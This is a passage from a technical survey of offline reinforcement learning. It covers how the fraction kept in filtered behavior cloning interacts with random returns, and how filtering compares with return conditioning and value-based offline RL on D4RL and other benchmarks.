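| Walker2d medium-expert | 76% | 1.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 90% | −0.1 |

The gain is large at the top of the table and absent at the bottom, but the gains in the middle follow no clear order. Hopper medium has a lower ratio than Hopper medium-expert, yet filtering gained 4 points on medium and 58 on medium-expert. The datasets differ in the source of their spread, which comes from two policies in medium-expert and from variation among one policy's runs in medium. The choice of X should therefore take into account how many policies produced the data, not only the histogram.

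Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, propose a more careful summary called the positive-sided variance. It is the average of (G − mean)² over all episodes, with episodes below the mean counted as zero. A high value means some returns are far above average. If returns are either 0 or 1 and a share p are 1, it equals p(1 − p)², which is largest at p = 1/3. Hong and colleagues argue that the positive-sided variance indicates how much a learner can improve on the behavior policy. On datasets where it was extremely low, none of their sampling strategies helped.

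The measure indicates whether to filter but not how much data to keep, and it doesn't predict the size of the gain well. For the AntMaze datasets above, it is 0.120 for umaze, 0.128 for medium-play and 0.096 for medium-diverse. Removing the failures added 5, 42 and 37 points, respectively.

Returns also don't show which states the episodes visit. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore describes a dataset by two numbers, its normalized average return and its normalized count of distinct state-action pairs. When the average return was high, plain BC was competitive with the best offline RL methods, which again suggests leaving such datasets unfiltered.

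*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) applies similar measures to job scheduling and concludes that coverage mattered more than quality. That result comes from a value-based learner, which can make better use of poor solutions than a clone can. The paper also warns that neither measure captures whether the data has enough examples near the states that a good policy visits. In a filtered dataset, this kind of coverage matters most.

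Some methods use the dataset itself to determine how much to keep. *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode whose average reward per step is above the dataset mean. When the data come from two well-separated policies and episodes have equal length, the mean falls between the two groups, so the rule keeps the good share p without needing an estimate of it. When the data come from a single policy, the rule discards roughly half of the dataset for little benefit.

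The rule was tested on mixtures of random, medium and expert data with three offline RL algorithms, but not with plain BC. All three improved on HalfCheetah. IQL's return, for example, rose from 7,473 to 10,155. On Ant, a four-legged robot, five of the six filtered versions did worse than the unfiltered ones. The rule doesn't account for how many episodes remain after filtering, so it would be sensible to add a minimum.

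Hong and colleagues sample each episode with a weight w proportional to exp(G/α), where G is the return rescaled to run from 0 to 1, instead of using a hard cut. As α increases from near zero, sampling shifts from only the best episode to plain BC. The effective share of the data, (Σw)² / (N · Σw²), also depends on how the returns are distributed. With α = 0.1 and evenly spread returns, it is about 20%. With the same α and a dataset in which 10% of episodes succeed and the rest fail, it is 10%, because each success gets about 22,000 times the weight of a failure.

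One value of α can therefore suit datasets that would need different values of X. Hong and colleagues tested the weighting on 62 D4RL datasets with BC and three offline RL algorithms. It improved results considerably on mixed datasets with few successes and did at least as well as uniform sampling on ordinary ones. The user still has to choose α. The rescaling also stretches even a narrow spread of returns to the full range, so on data from a single policy, the weights can heavily favor some episodes over others that are almost as good.

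## Adjusting the fraction when returns depend on chance

When returns depend partly on chance, lucky episodes rank near the top, so keeping only a small top fraction can train the clone to take risky actions that succeeded by luck. Keeping more data often helps, but in some problems no fraction gives a good policy, even with unlimited data. Most of the evidence comes from small constructed problems, because the standard benchmarks contain little such randomness.

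### A safe action and a gamble

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Each episode is a single decision. In half of the episodes, the agent takes a safe action that returns 0.6. In the other half, it takes a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.3. The last column shows what would happen if the gamble always returned 0.3.

| Kept fraction | Gambles among kept episodes | Mean return of kept episodes | Clone's expected return | Same, if the gamble always paid 0.3 |
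|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 60% | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 38% | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 65% | 23% | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 38% | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Winning gambles make up 15% of the data and rank above every safe episode. The top 10% therefore contains only winning gambles, and a policy cloned from it always gambles and earns 0.30, less than plain BC. Widening the cut adds safe episodes until all of them are included at 65%, and after that it adds only losing gambles. No cut produces a clone that earns 0.6, because every cut that includes safe episodes also includes the winning gambles ranked above them. Without the randomness, every cut up to 50% would be optimal.

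Collecting more episodes doesn't help, since the top 10% of a million episodes would still all be gambles. The mean return of the kept episodes is also misleading here, because it is highest for the strictest cut, which produces the worst policy.

The filter goes wrong because it favors the action more likely to pass the threshold, even when that action's average return is lower. This can also happen when returns vary smoothly. Suppose two equally common actions have normally distributed returns, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5, the other with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. Keeping the top 10% selects mostly the second action, and the clone averages 51.6, compared with 55 for plain BC. Keeping about 65% works best and gives an average of 56.8.

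If the standard deviations are swapped, the top 10% contains almost only the better action and the clone earns about 60. A strict cut is therefore risky when a worse action has the more variable returns, not whenever returns are random.

### Problems that no cut can solve

Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed three one-step problems to show how return-conditioned policies fail when rewards are random. The first has only one action, so a filter can do no harm there. The other two offer a choice, and a small number ε sets the probabilities:

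- Sure thing or long shot: one action always pays 1 − ε, and the other pays 1 with probability ε and otherwise 0. The behavior policy takes each half the time.
- Rare good action: one action pays 1 with probability 1 − ε, and the other pays 1 with probability ε. The behavior policy takes the good one only a fraction ε of the time.

The following table shows the results of applying a top-% cut to both problems with ε = 0.1 and ties broken at random. The best possible policy earns 0.90 in each.

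| Kept fraction | Sure thing or long shot | Rare good action |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| 55% | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The two problems call for opposite adjustments. In the first, successful long shots make up 5% of the data, and keeping more data dilutes them. A return-conditioned policy has an advantage here because conditioning on a return of exactly 0.9 selects only the sure thing, whereas a percentile cut also includes all higher returns.

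In the second problem, 18% of the episodes succeed. Half of those successes come from each action, because the good action succeeds nine times as often but the behavior policy takes it only a ninth as often. A clone trained only on the successes therefore picks each action half the time. Keeping a larger fraction adds failures, nearly all from the bad action, and makes the clone worse. Filtering still improves a lot on plain BC, but the clone's success rate can't exceed 0.50.

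Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, tested this second problem with 1,000 recorded choices, calling the small probability p. Their version of %BC kept only the choices that paid 1. Given their set-up, the expected rewards are:

| p | Share of choices that pay 1 | Plain BC | Successes only | Always the better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
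| 0.2 | 32% | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 42% | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 48% | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As calculated, %BC was indifferent between the actions at every p in the experiment. In 2024, Wang, Yang and colleagues repeated the test with 10,000 choices in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. BC, %BC and Decision Transformer all fell well short of the best policy, while two methods that estimate expected returns came close to it.

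With 1,000 choices and p = 0.1, the better action appears about 100 times and succeeds about 90 times. The worse one appears about 900 times and also succeeds about 90 times. Comparing success rates in the full dataset easily identifies the better action, but a filter that discards failures removes the information needed to calculate those rates.

### Random rewards, random dynamics and random starts

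Chance can enter an episode in three places, and each affects a filter differently. With random rewards, as in the examples so far, the same action in the same state gives different rewards. The clone can't learn from the difference because nothing it observes before acting predicts which reward will follow.

With random dynamics, the same action can lead to different next states. Yang and colleagues give an example in which one action has a 1% chance of reaching a state worth 100 and otherwise earns nothing, while another action always earns 10. If both actions are equally common in the data, 0.5% of episodes earn 100. Keeping the top 0.5% leaves only these lucky episodes, and a policy cloned from them earns 1 on average. If the top 10% is kept instead, lucky episodes make up one-twentieth of it, and the cloned policy earns 9.55 on average. Rare luck therefore does little damage as long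 as the kept fraction is much larger than the share of lucky episodes.

Random dynamics cause a second problem in longer tasks. A strict filter tends to remove episodes in which a robot slipped by chance, along with their examples of how to recover, even though the trained policy will still slip as often as before.

Random starting states are a milder problem. If everything after the start is deterministic, repeating a recorded action sequence from the same start earns the same return, so the actions in a high-return episode are not misleading. But the filter may keep only the easy starts. Here is another invented example, in which all four kinds of episode are equally common:

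| Start | Action | Return | Return minus the average for that start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Good | 100 | +10 |
| Easy | Poor | 80 | −10 |
| Hard | Good | 50 | +15 |
| Hard | Poor | 20 | −15 |

The top 50% by return consists of all the episodes with easy starts, including those with the poor action. The clone therefore has no training data from hard starts and must extrapolate there. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound for %BC allows random starting states in its near-determinism term, but it also requires the kept data to cover every start, and here the data covers only the easy ones.

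Hong and colleagues correct for such lucky starts by subtracting the starting state's expected return from each episode's return. They estimate the expected return with a linear regression of episode returns on starting states. In the example above, the top 50% by this adjusted score contains exactly the good actions from both starts. A very strict cut can still fail, because the top 25% would contain only episodes from hard starts, where the choice of action matters more. Ranking episodes within groups of similar starts and keeping the same fraction of each group avoids this.

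On D4RL's locomotion data, Hong and colleagues found no visible difference between weighting episodes by raw returns and by adjusted returns. They suggest that the starting states there are too similar for the adjustment to matter. It could matter more in robot manipulation, where objects begin in different places. For example, ranking demonstrations by length would tend to favor those in which the object happened to start near its destination.

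The correction works only if the agent can observe what makes a start easy. A hidden advantage, such as a weaker opponent, has the same effect as random dynamics because neither the regression nor the clone receives it as input.

### Why the standard benchmarks hardly test this

D4RL's locomotion tasks are deterministic, and *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes Atari games as nearly deterministic. Randomness in the behavior policy differs from randomness in the environment, because if an agent takes an unusual action by chance and it works, the action is in the data and the clone can copy it.

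Copying is never perfect, and Wang and colleagues argue that this brings back a form of randomness even in deterministic environments. Some behavior earns a high return but is hard to reproduce, such as running at the edge of falling over. An imprecise clone of it may fall, so a slower gait is safer. This could lower the scores of very strict cuts on Hopper or Walker2d, but the published sweeps don't distinguish this effect from that of having less data.

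Bhargava and colleagues did add randomness to the locomotion tasks, but only when testing policies that they had already trained on ordinary D4RL data. At each step, they added Gaussian noise to the action with a fixed probability:

| Setting | Probability of noise at each step | Standard deviation of the noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert data, moderate noise | 0.25 | 0.25 | BC, CQL and Decision Transformer lost a similar share of their scores |
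| Medium-replay data, stronger noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | CQL lost less than the other two |

This experiment measures how well a trained policy performs under disturbances. The noise did not affect the returns in the training data, so a filter could not select episodes that were lucky because of it. Testing the effect of lucky returns requires the same randomness during data collection and evaluation.

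Yang and colleagues did this with several simulated robots, including Hopper and HalfCheetah. They added noise to the actions in both phases and collected 1,000 episodes for most tasks. Their method and a related one generally did better than Decision Transformer, but they ran %BC only on the two-action problem. Each robot dataset also came from a single trained policy, so filtering by return would have selected for little except luck.

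They also ran tests on FrozenLake, a grid world with slippery ice where the agent sometimes moves sideways instead of in the direction it chose. The data consisted of 100 episodes from a trained agent that took a random action 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. With 30% random actions, Decision Transformer did about as well as their method. With 70%, Decision Transformer did little better than plain BC, while their method still learned reasonable policies.

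Paster and colleagues built three tasks with random outcomes. The first is a gambling problem with three equally common actions. One always returns 1, and another returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A third of the episodes that returned 1 came from this gamble and the rest from the safe action, so a clone of those episodes would average −0.17. The second task is Connect Four against an opponent that leaves the rightmost column open with 20% probability. Some of the data comes from a policy that always plays in that column, which presumably wins only when the opponent fails to block it. The third is a simplified version of the puzzle 2048, in which the agent earns 1 for creating a 128 tile.

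They compared Decision Transformer and CQL with ESPER, their own method, which the next part explains. The table gives the best average return of each method, with the spread over three seeds:

| Task | Steps of data | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 100,000 | −0.02 ± 0.24 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Connect Four | 1,000,000 | 0.80 ± 0.07 | 0.61 ± 0.05 | 0.99 ± 0.03 |
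| 2048 | 5,000,000 | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.09 | 0.81 ± 0.06 |

Decision Transformer's Connect Four score is uncertain, because the paper's text puts it at no more than 0.2. On 2048, Decision Transformer did no better with the full dataset than with 5% of it, which is what one would expect if luck was the main obstacle. These results are indirect evidence about %BC. Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider the two approaches quite similar when the aim is a high return, but a percentile cut can be wide enough to reduce the share of lucky trajectories, and none of these comparisons varied X, the percentage of data kept.

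Mild randomness doesn't always make selection by return harmful. Hong and colleagues modified three classic control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, so that a random action replaced the chosen one 10% of the time. Giving high-return episodes more weight still worked better than uniform sampling. However, they used CQL, whose value estimates average over good and bad luck, a protection that plain cloning lacks.

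In *Follow the Winners*, De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) study the problem in online training, where the agent keeps collecting new episodes. They train language-model agents by repeatedly drawing a small random batch of C recent episodes and imitating the best K. They show that this selection favors risk, but only up to a limit that depends on the ratio K/C, which corresponds to the kept fraction. In their analysis, GRPO, a common method that compares each attempt's reward with its group's average, is neutral towards risk.

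Selecting within small batches also favors lucky episodes less than a cut across the whole dataset does. In the safe-or-gamble example, a learner could imitate the best episode from each random batch of ten. About 20% of these batches contain no winning gamble, so their best episode is a safe one. The resulting clone earns 0.36, compared with 0.30 for a clone trained on the top 10% of the full dataset. Both still earn less than plain BC.

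### Ranking by expected return

The direct remedy is to rank episodes by the return their behavior would earn on average. In the safe-or-gamble example, every safe episode would score 0.6 and every gamble 0.3, whether it won or lost. Cloning the top 50% or less would then use only safe episodes and earn 0.6.

Estimating that average is easy when the file records which policy produced each episode. The gamble appears better than the safe action 30% of the time when judged by a single episode, 3% by the average of five and about 0.1% by the average of 20. Robomimic's machine-generated data has 300 runs from each saved copy of the agent, so one could rank the copies by average return and keep all the runs from the best ones. In a replay buffer, neighboring episodes come from similar policies, so a moving average of returns might serve the same purpose if the file preserves the order of the episodes.

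Without such labels, the estimate has to come from the episodes themselves. Training a network to predict the return from a whole trajectory doesn't work, because the trajectory shows whether the gamble succeeded and the network would reproduce the lucky return. The estimate must depend on what the agent did but not on the outcomes of chance events.

ESPER does this in three stages. First, a network sorts the trajectories into clusters. Its training objective rewards clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes clusters that help a second network predict the next state. The penalty discourages a cluster of only winning gambles, which would reveal the outcome in advance, but not a cluster of all gambles, which reveals only the action. Second, a model estimates the average return of each cluster. Third, a return-conditioned policy trains on these averages instead of the original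 returns.

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy that remembers the episode so far can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome doesn't change the probabilities of the next states. In a random environment, an episode's own return usually fails this condition, but the average return of a cluster of episodes can satisfy it.

Paster and colleagues note that the method needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, that its adversarial training is sensitive to settings, and that its results vary with the clustering. Yang and colleagues add that it doesn't account for random rewards, because the penalty concerns only next states. It can also confuse two behaviors that have the same average return, and a policy trained on both may mix them.

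Dichotomy of Control replaces the requested return with a learned code that summarizes the future of an episode. Training requires that the code add no information about the next reward or state beyond what the past and the current action already provide (zero conditional mutual information). The code can therefore describe what the agent will do, but not whether it will be lucky. A separate model estimates the expected return for each code, and at test time the program samples many codes and uses the one with the highest estimate.

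Yang and colleagues prove that, under ideal training, this estimate equals the return the policy actually earns. The method covers both random rewards and random dynamics, and it scored close to the best possible on the two-action problem. It doesn't solve stitching, and Wang and colleagues criticize its complicated training and the extra steps it needs at test time.

Wang and colleagues instead train a critic, a network that estimates the mean and variance of the return after each action. While the policy learns to imitate the data, the critic pushes it towards actions whose expected return matches the requested return. Similar estimates could rank data for cloning, but they would rank single steps instead of whole episodes, which would bring the method closer to value-based offline RL.

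The critic must estimate the average return without bias. Wang and colleagues let the user bias its training towards high-return data, which can make its estimates too optimistic again. For example, fitting IQL's lopsided squared error directly to the gamble's returns with τ = 0.8 would give an estimate of 0.63, higher than the safe action's 0.6. IQL reduces this risk by first averaging over outcomes in Q(s, a) and applying the lopsided error only when it compares actions.

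## Deciding between filtered cloning, return conditioning and offline RL

On most D4RL datasets, the best value-based methods now clearly outperform 10%BC. The main exceptions are datasets with many expert episodes, where all the good methods score about the same, and tasks that give a single reward at the end of each episode. Decision Transformer scores about as well as filtered cloning in most comparisons and takes longer to train.

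### Dense rewards

In the locomotion tasks, where the agent earns a reward at almost every step, offline RL scored higher than filtering when Emmons and colleagues ran CQL on the v2 data in 2021. CQL averaged 71.3 on six D4RL datasets, 12 points more than their filtered BC. Earlier that year, Chen and colleagues had reported averages of 61.6 for 10%BC, 61.7 for Decision Transformer and only 50.5 for CQL on the same six datasets, but they copied CQL's scores from its original paper, which used the older v0 data.

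Their full comparison covers twelve datasets. It includes Onestep RL, which estimates the value of the behavior policy and improves on that policy only once:

| Data | Filtered BC | RvS-R | Decision Transformer | TD3+BC | Onestep RL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 10.1 |
| Medium | 58.1 | 57.8 | 61.4 | 63.8 | 74.8 | 65.5 |
| Medium-replay | 59.7 | 57.4 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 61.7 | 77.1 |
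| Medium-expert | 104.3 | 100.0 | 100.8 | 99.6 | 102.2 | 99.1 |
| Average | 56.2 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 58.2 | 61.4 | 63.0 |

Filtered BC has the highest score on medium-expert data, and its overall average is within 2 points of TD3+BC's. Low scores on random data pull every average down, and without them filtered BC averages 74.0 and CQL 80.6. Most of the scores for Decision Transformer, TD3+BC and Onestep RL come from the original papers, so differences of a point or two may only be due to different code or tuning.

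In 2022, Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared two cloning algorithms (plain BC and %BC), two return-conditioned algorithms (RvS and Decision Transformer) and two offline RL algorithms (TD3+BC and IQL). They chose D4RL datasets with very different properties, from AntMaze, HalfCheetah and a task in which a simulated robot hand turns a pen. For each algorithm, they tried a few values of one setting, tested each value for 100 episodes per seed, and reported the best result.

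The experiment tried two values of ρ for %BC, 0.02 and 0.1, but three settings each for RvS, TD3+BC and IQL. Picking the best of three noisy results instead of two gives those methods a small advantage. The experiment also tried no fractions between 10% and plain BC, so it would miss a peak at 20–40%. The results include only the better of the two %BC scores, so they don't show which fraction produced it.

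TD3+BC and IQL beat the other four algorithms on most of these datasets. The exception was the pen data recorded from humans, which has only 25 trajectories. On that dataset, Decision Transformer beat IQL, and TD3+BC was highly unstable. Choosing between keeping 2% and 10% of the data makes little sense here, because 10% is two or three trajectories and 2% is less than one.

Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022), in *CORL*, provide a broader comparison, in which one team implemented all the methods. The scores below include algorithms from 2023 and are averages over four seeds, taken at the end of training:

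| Data | BC | 10%BC | Decision Transformer | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL | ReBRAC | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 53.1 | 55.1 | 58.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 | 65.6 | 84.1 | 87.6 |
| Medium-replay | 29.1 | 49.5 | 60.2 | 65.0 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.9 |
| Medium-expert | 69.1 | 103.3 | 103.0 | 100.7 | 101.5 | 104.6 | 108.4 | 108.2 |
| Average | 50.4 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 89.7 | 92.9 |

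EDAC trains many value networks, uses the lowest of their estimates and penalizes the networks for being too similar. It leads on locomotion but scores 0 on AntMaze, so it is a risky default.

ReBRAC is a safer choice. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built it by adding deeper networks, larger batches and normalization between layers to TD3+BC. It also penalizes departures from the recorded actions in both the value estimate and the policy. In their own tests on 18 locomotion datasets, ReBRAC averaged 81.2, compared with 72.9 for IQL and 70.3 for TD3+BC. They tuned all three the same way, then scored them on ten new seeds.

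On medium-expert data, 10%BC is only 5 points behind ReBRAC. On medium and medium-replay data, the gap is 27 to 29 points, and no choice of X could close all of it. On HalfCheetah medium, for instance, ReBRAC scores 64, while the best recorded episode scores 45 and a good clone of it would score about the same.

Whether 10%BC beats Decision Transformer depends on when training stops. In *CORL*, 10%BC scores 4.5 points lower at the end of training (69.3 against 73.8) but 3.2 points higher at each method's best checkpoint (80.7 against 77.5). On HalfCheetah medium-replay, 10%BC falls from 42.3 at its best to 23.6 at the end, below plain BC's final 35.7. The filter leaves about 20 episodes of that dataset, and training ran for one million gradient steps, so the network probably memorized those episodes.

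The most recent of these comparisons, *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025), reimplements the main algorithms from scratch but does not include %BC. On the twelve datasets of Emmons and colleagues, ReBRAC now averages 69.5, IQL 61.2, TD3+BC 58.2 and plain BC 39.8. The TD3+BC and plain BC averages are almost identical to those from 2021 (58.2 and 39.6), so it seems fair to compare the old filtered BC average of 56.2 with the new scores. On that basis, filtered BC is about 13 points behind ReBRAC and 5 behind IQL.

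CQL is harder to rank because its results vary. It averages 63.0 in the 2021 comparison and 52.1 in the 2025 one, and *CORL* describes it as extremely sensitive to its settings. A paper in which %BC beats CQL therefore does not show that %BC beats offline RL in general.

### Sparse and delayed rewards

Filtering has a natural advantage when rewards are rare, because it needs only the total. A value-based method has to carry the reward back through every step of the episode. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2021 with Key-to-Door and with a version of Hopper that pays the whole return at the last step:

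| Task | %BC | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-to-Door, 1,000 episodes | 69.9% | 71.8% | 13.1% |
| Key-to-Door, 10,000 episodes | 95.1% | 94.6% | 13.3% |
| Hopper medium, delayed reward | 65.9 | 60.7 | 5.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay, delayed reward | 70.6 | 78.5 | 2.0 |
| Hopper medium-expert, delayed reward | 102.6 | 107.3 | 9.0 |

CQL fails on all five, and neither of the other two methods consistently beats the other. Ten times as much data helps both of them in Key-to-Door but does not help CQL.

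AntMaze also has a sparse reward, but the results there are very different. These are average success rates over its six datasets:

| Method | Emmons and colleagues, 2021 | *CORL* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BC | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| Filtered BC | 41.4 (successes only) | 19.7 (top 10%) |
| Decision Transformer | 19.8 | 18.1 |
| RvS-R | 25.6 | not run |
| CQL | 11.4 | 50.7 |
| IQL | not run | 57.2 |
| ReBRAC | not run | 78.4 |

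In 2021, cloning the successes looked close to the best available method. It now trails ReBRAC by 37 points.

The two filtered BC scores also differ widely. On medium-play, keeping all the successful trajectories gave 42.1, while keeping the top 10% gave 2.0. Both filters leave only successes there, and the 10% cut keeps about half as many, which seems too small a difference to explain the gap. Overtraining doesn't explain it either, since the best checkpoint in the 10% run reached only 6.3. The codebases differ in other ways, and neither result identifies the cause. A low filtered BC score on AntMaze may therefore reflect the implementation more than the method.

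In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues moved the reward to the last step in all nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets. CQL's average fell from 83.6 to 40.8, while Decision Transformer's fell only from 77.5 to 76.6. They concluded that Decision Transformer is the best choice for sparse rewards, but the only cloning baseline in this test was plain BC, which scored 38.7.

Omori and colleagues added the missing baseline in 2025. They used the same settings and five seeds, and they also trained Decision Transformer on the filtered data:

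| Data | Plain BC | CQL | Decision Transformer | 10%BC | Decision Transformer on the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 53.9 | 43.9 | 63.1 | 60.8 | 60.2 |
| Medium-replay | 14.6 | 49.0 | 58.8 | 69.4 | 60.5 |
| Medium-expert | 47.7 | 29.4 | 104.3 | 104.6 | 98.0 |
| Average | 38.7 | 40.8 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 72.9 |

10%BC beats Decision Transformer by an average of 2.8 points across the nine datasets, but 86% of the total difference comes from Hopper medium-replay, where it leads by 21.9. Its average lead on the other eight is 0.4 points. It wins on seven of the nine datasets, but four of those wins are by less than 2.5 points. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across seeds, the overall average lead is about 1.6 standard errors.

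The Robomimic results are just as close. On the machine-generated data for Lift and Can, cloning only the successes gave a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for Decision Transformer and 0.91 for Decision Transformer trained on successes, with spreads of 0.04 to 0.05. Plain BC scored 0.45 and CQL 0.30. Filtered cloning is thus at least as good as Decision Transformer on this data, and it is the better first choice because its network has about half as many parameters and trains in about a third of the time.

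These experiments don't show that filtering beats offline RL whenever rewards are sparse. Moving the return to the last step makes the final reward depend on the whole episode, which the current state doesn't reveal. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that this may break the assumption behind value estimates. In AntMaze, the reward depends only on the robot's current position, and IQL and ReBRAC do far better than any cloned policy. Omori and colleagues tested neither method. Before choosing a method for a sparse task, it therefore helps to check whether the current state is enough to predict the reward.

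### Return conditioning as a soft filter

The similar scores of filtering and conditioning are no coincidence. With unlimited data, a return-conditioned policy that is asked for a return f learns, in the notation of Brandfonbrener and colleagues,

π(a|s, f) = β(a|s) · P(g = f | s, a) / P(g = f | s)

This is the target policy of %BC with "g is at least g_ρ" replaced by "g equals f". Asking for a return of f amounts to cloning only the episodes that earned exactly f. The user can change f after training, whereas changing X requires a new training run.

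In practice, a network applies the filter only approximately because it has to generalize between nearby returns. How closely its return follows the target depends on the data. In the Walker2d medium-expert test described earlier, RvS-R followed either the medium or the expert behavior, whatever target it received. Emmons and colleagues interpret this as the policy imitating a subset of the demonstrations without an explicit filter. Chen and colleagues found that Decision Transformer's return followed the target almost exactly for HalfCheetah and Walker2d on the medium-replay data, which comes from policies of many skill levels.

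Omori and colleagues go further and argue that, with sparse rewards, the return input only separates good trajectories from bad ones. In their version of D4RL, the remaining return is constant until the last step, so the input is just a label for the trajectory. If the label does nothing else, removing the bad trajectories should leave the transformer's score unchanged. The average fell from 75.4 to 72.9, which they take as a sign that Decision Transformer also learns from low-quality trajectories.

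The fall is weak evidence for that, or against their own argument, because it is only about 1.1 standard errors. The changes on individual datasets range from a gain of 11.2 points on Hopper medium-replay to a loss of 15.4 on HalfCheetah medium-expert. The spread between seeds on HalfCheetah medium-expert also rose from 1 to 20, so some runs probably failed. The filtered data did not cause this, since 10%BC scored 93.0 on it with a spread of 1.

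The target return may have contributed to the transformer's lower score after filtering. The paper lists a target of 6,000 for HalfCheetah, but the expert episodes left after filtering have returns of around 11,000. If every run used that target, the filtered transformer had no training examples with returns near it. The unfiltered transformer reached expert level anyway, perhaps because its training data covered a wider range of returns. The drop is also specific to D4RL, since filtering didn't lower the transformer's score on Robomimic.

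The experiment also shows that 10%BC leads on D4RL because of its simpler network, not its filter. Filtering the transformer's data lowered the score by 2.5 points, and replacing the transformer with a small ordinary network trained on the same filtered data raised it by 5.3, for a net lead of 2.8 points.

The soft filter can fail, as it does on AntMaze. Decision Transformer and RvS-R score 19.8 and 25.6 there, even though their labels separate successes from failures, while a clone trained only on the successes scores 41.4. When most of the data is bad and the good part is easy to identify, removing the bad part is more reliable than labeling it.

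### When conditioning makes better use of low-return data

Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect return conditioning to beat %BC when low-return trajectories contain useful information about how to act. A network trained on them can reuse that information when the user asks for a high return. But the learning problem is harder, because the network has to represent both good and bad behavior.

The formal bounds don't establish this advantage for return conditioning. Conditioning uses all N trajectories, but its bound contains a factor of 1/α_f, where α_f is the smallest probability, over all states, of achieving the requested return. If α_f is 0.1, that factor is 10, while keeping only a tenth of the data multiplies the corresponding part of the %BC bound by about 1.8. With the other terms equal, %BC has the stronger guarantee, and any benefit from conditioning has to come from generalization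 that the bound doesn't measure.

The best evidence for such a benefit is from Atari, where Chen and colleagues used the same transformer for conditioning and cloning:

| Game | Decision Transformer | 10%BC | 100%BC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 138.9 | 211.1 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 104.2 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 85.2 | 111.9 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

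Decision Transformer beats 10%BC by a wide margin in Breakout and Pong. Judging by plain BC's gain over 10%BC, having more data accounts for a little under half of that lead in Breakout and about four fifths in Pong. The additional gain from the return input, which is the difference between the first and third columns, is largest in Breakout, at 129 points. Even there, with three seeds and spreads of 98 and 62, it is only about 1.9 standard errors. Conditioning is therefore a sensible choice when a filter would leave too little data, though plain BC is worth testing too.

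The amount of low-return data matters too. Bhargava and colleagues also trained on only the worst X% of trajectories. On medium-replay, Decision Transformer learned from this data about 33% faster than CQL. The two were similar on medium-expert, where the worst trajectories are less bad.

Return conditioning gives mixed results on small datasets of human demonstrations. On the pen data with 25 trajectories, *CORL* reports 27.0 for 10%BC, 67.7 for Decision Transformer and 71.0 for plain BC. Conditioning on returns therefore does much better than filtering here, but no better than ignoring returns. The offline RL methods IQL and ReBRAC score higher, at 78.5 and 103.2. In Kitchen, where filtering also lowered the average, the return-conditioned method RvS-R did far worse, averaging 1.0.

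### Why no fraction provides stitching

Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate stitching with three states and episodes of two steps. In state s2, the right action pays 1 and the wrong one pays 0. The data comes from two sources:

- Episodes that start in s0 choose the first action at random. One of the two actions leads to s2, where these episodes always take the wrong action. Their return is 0 either way.
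- Episodes that start in s1 go to s2 and take the right action there. Their return is 1.

At test time the agent starts in s0. The best policy goes to s2 and then takes the right action. The data contains both steps, but never in the same episode.

The next table shows what %BC would learn from unlimited data, assuming that half the episodes start in each place and that ties break at random.

| Kept fraction | Right first action in s0 | Right action in s2 | Success from s0 |
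|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | no data | 100% | undefined |
| 60% | 50% | 91% | 45% |
| 75% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 100% | 50% | 67% | 33% |

Keeping the top 50% or less removes every episode that starts in s0. Keeping more includes some of them, but their returns are all 0 whichever first action they took, so ranking by return can't identify the right action. The clone therefore succeeds less than half the time at any X. It can succeed only because it ignores how it reached s2 and copies the s1 episodes from there.

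A return-conditioned policy does no better. The data has no episode from s0 with a return of 1, so the policy's behavior is undefined if the user requests 1 there. If the user requests 0, the policy takes the right first action half the time, but it then takes the wrong action in s2 because the request is still 0.

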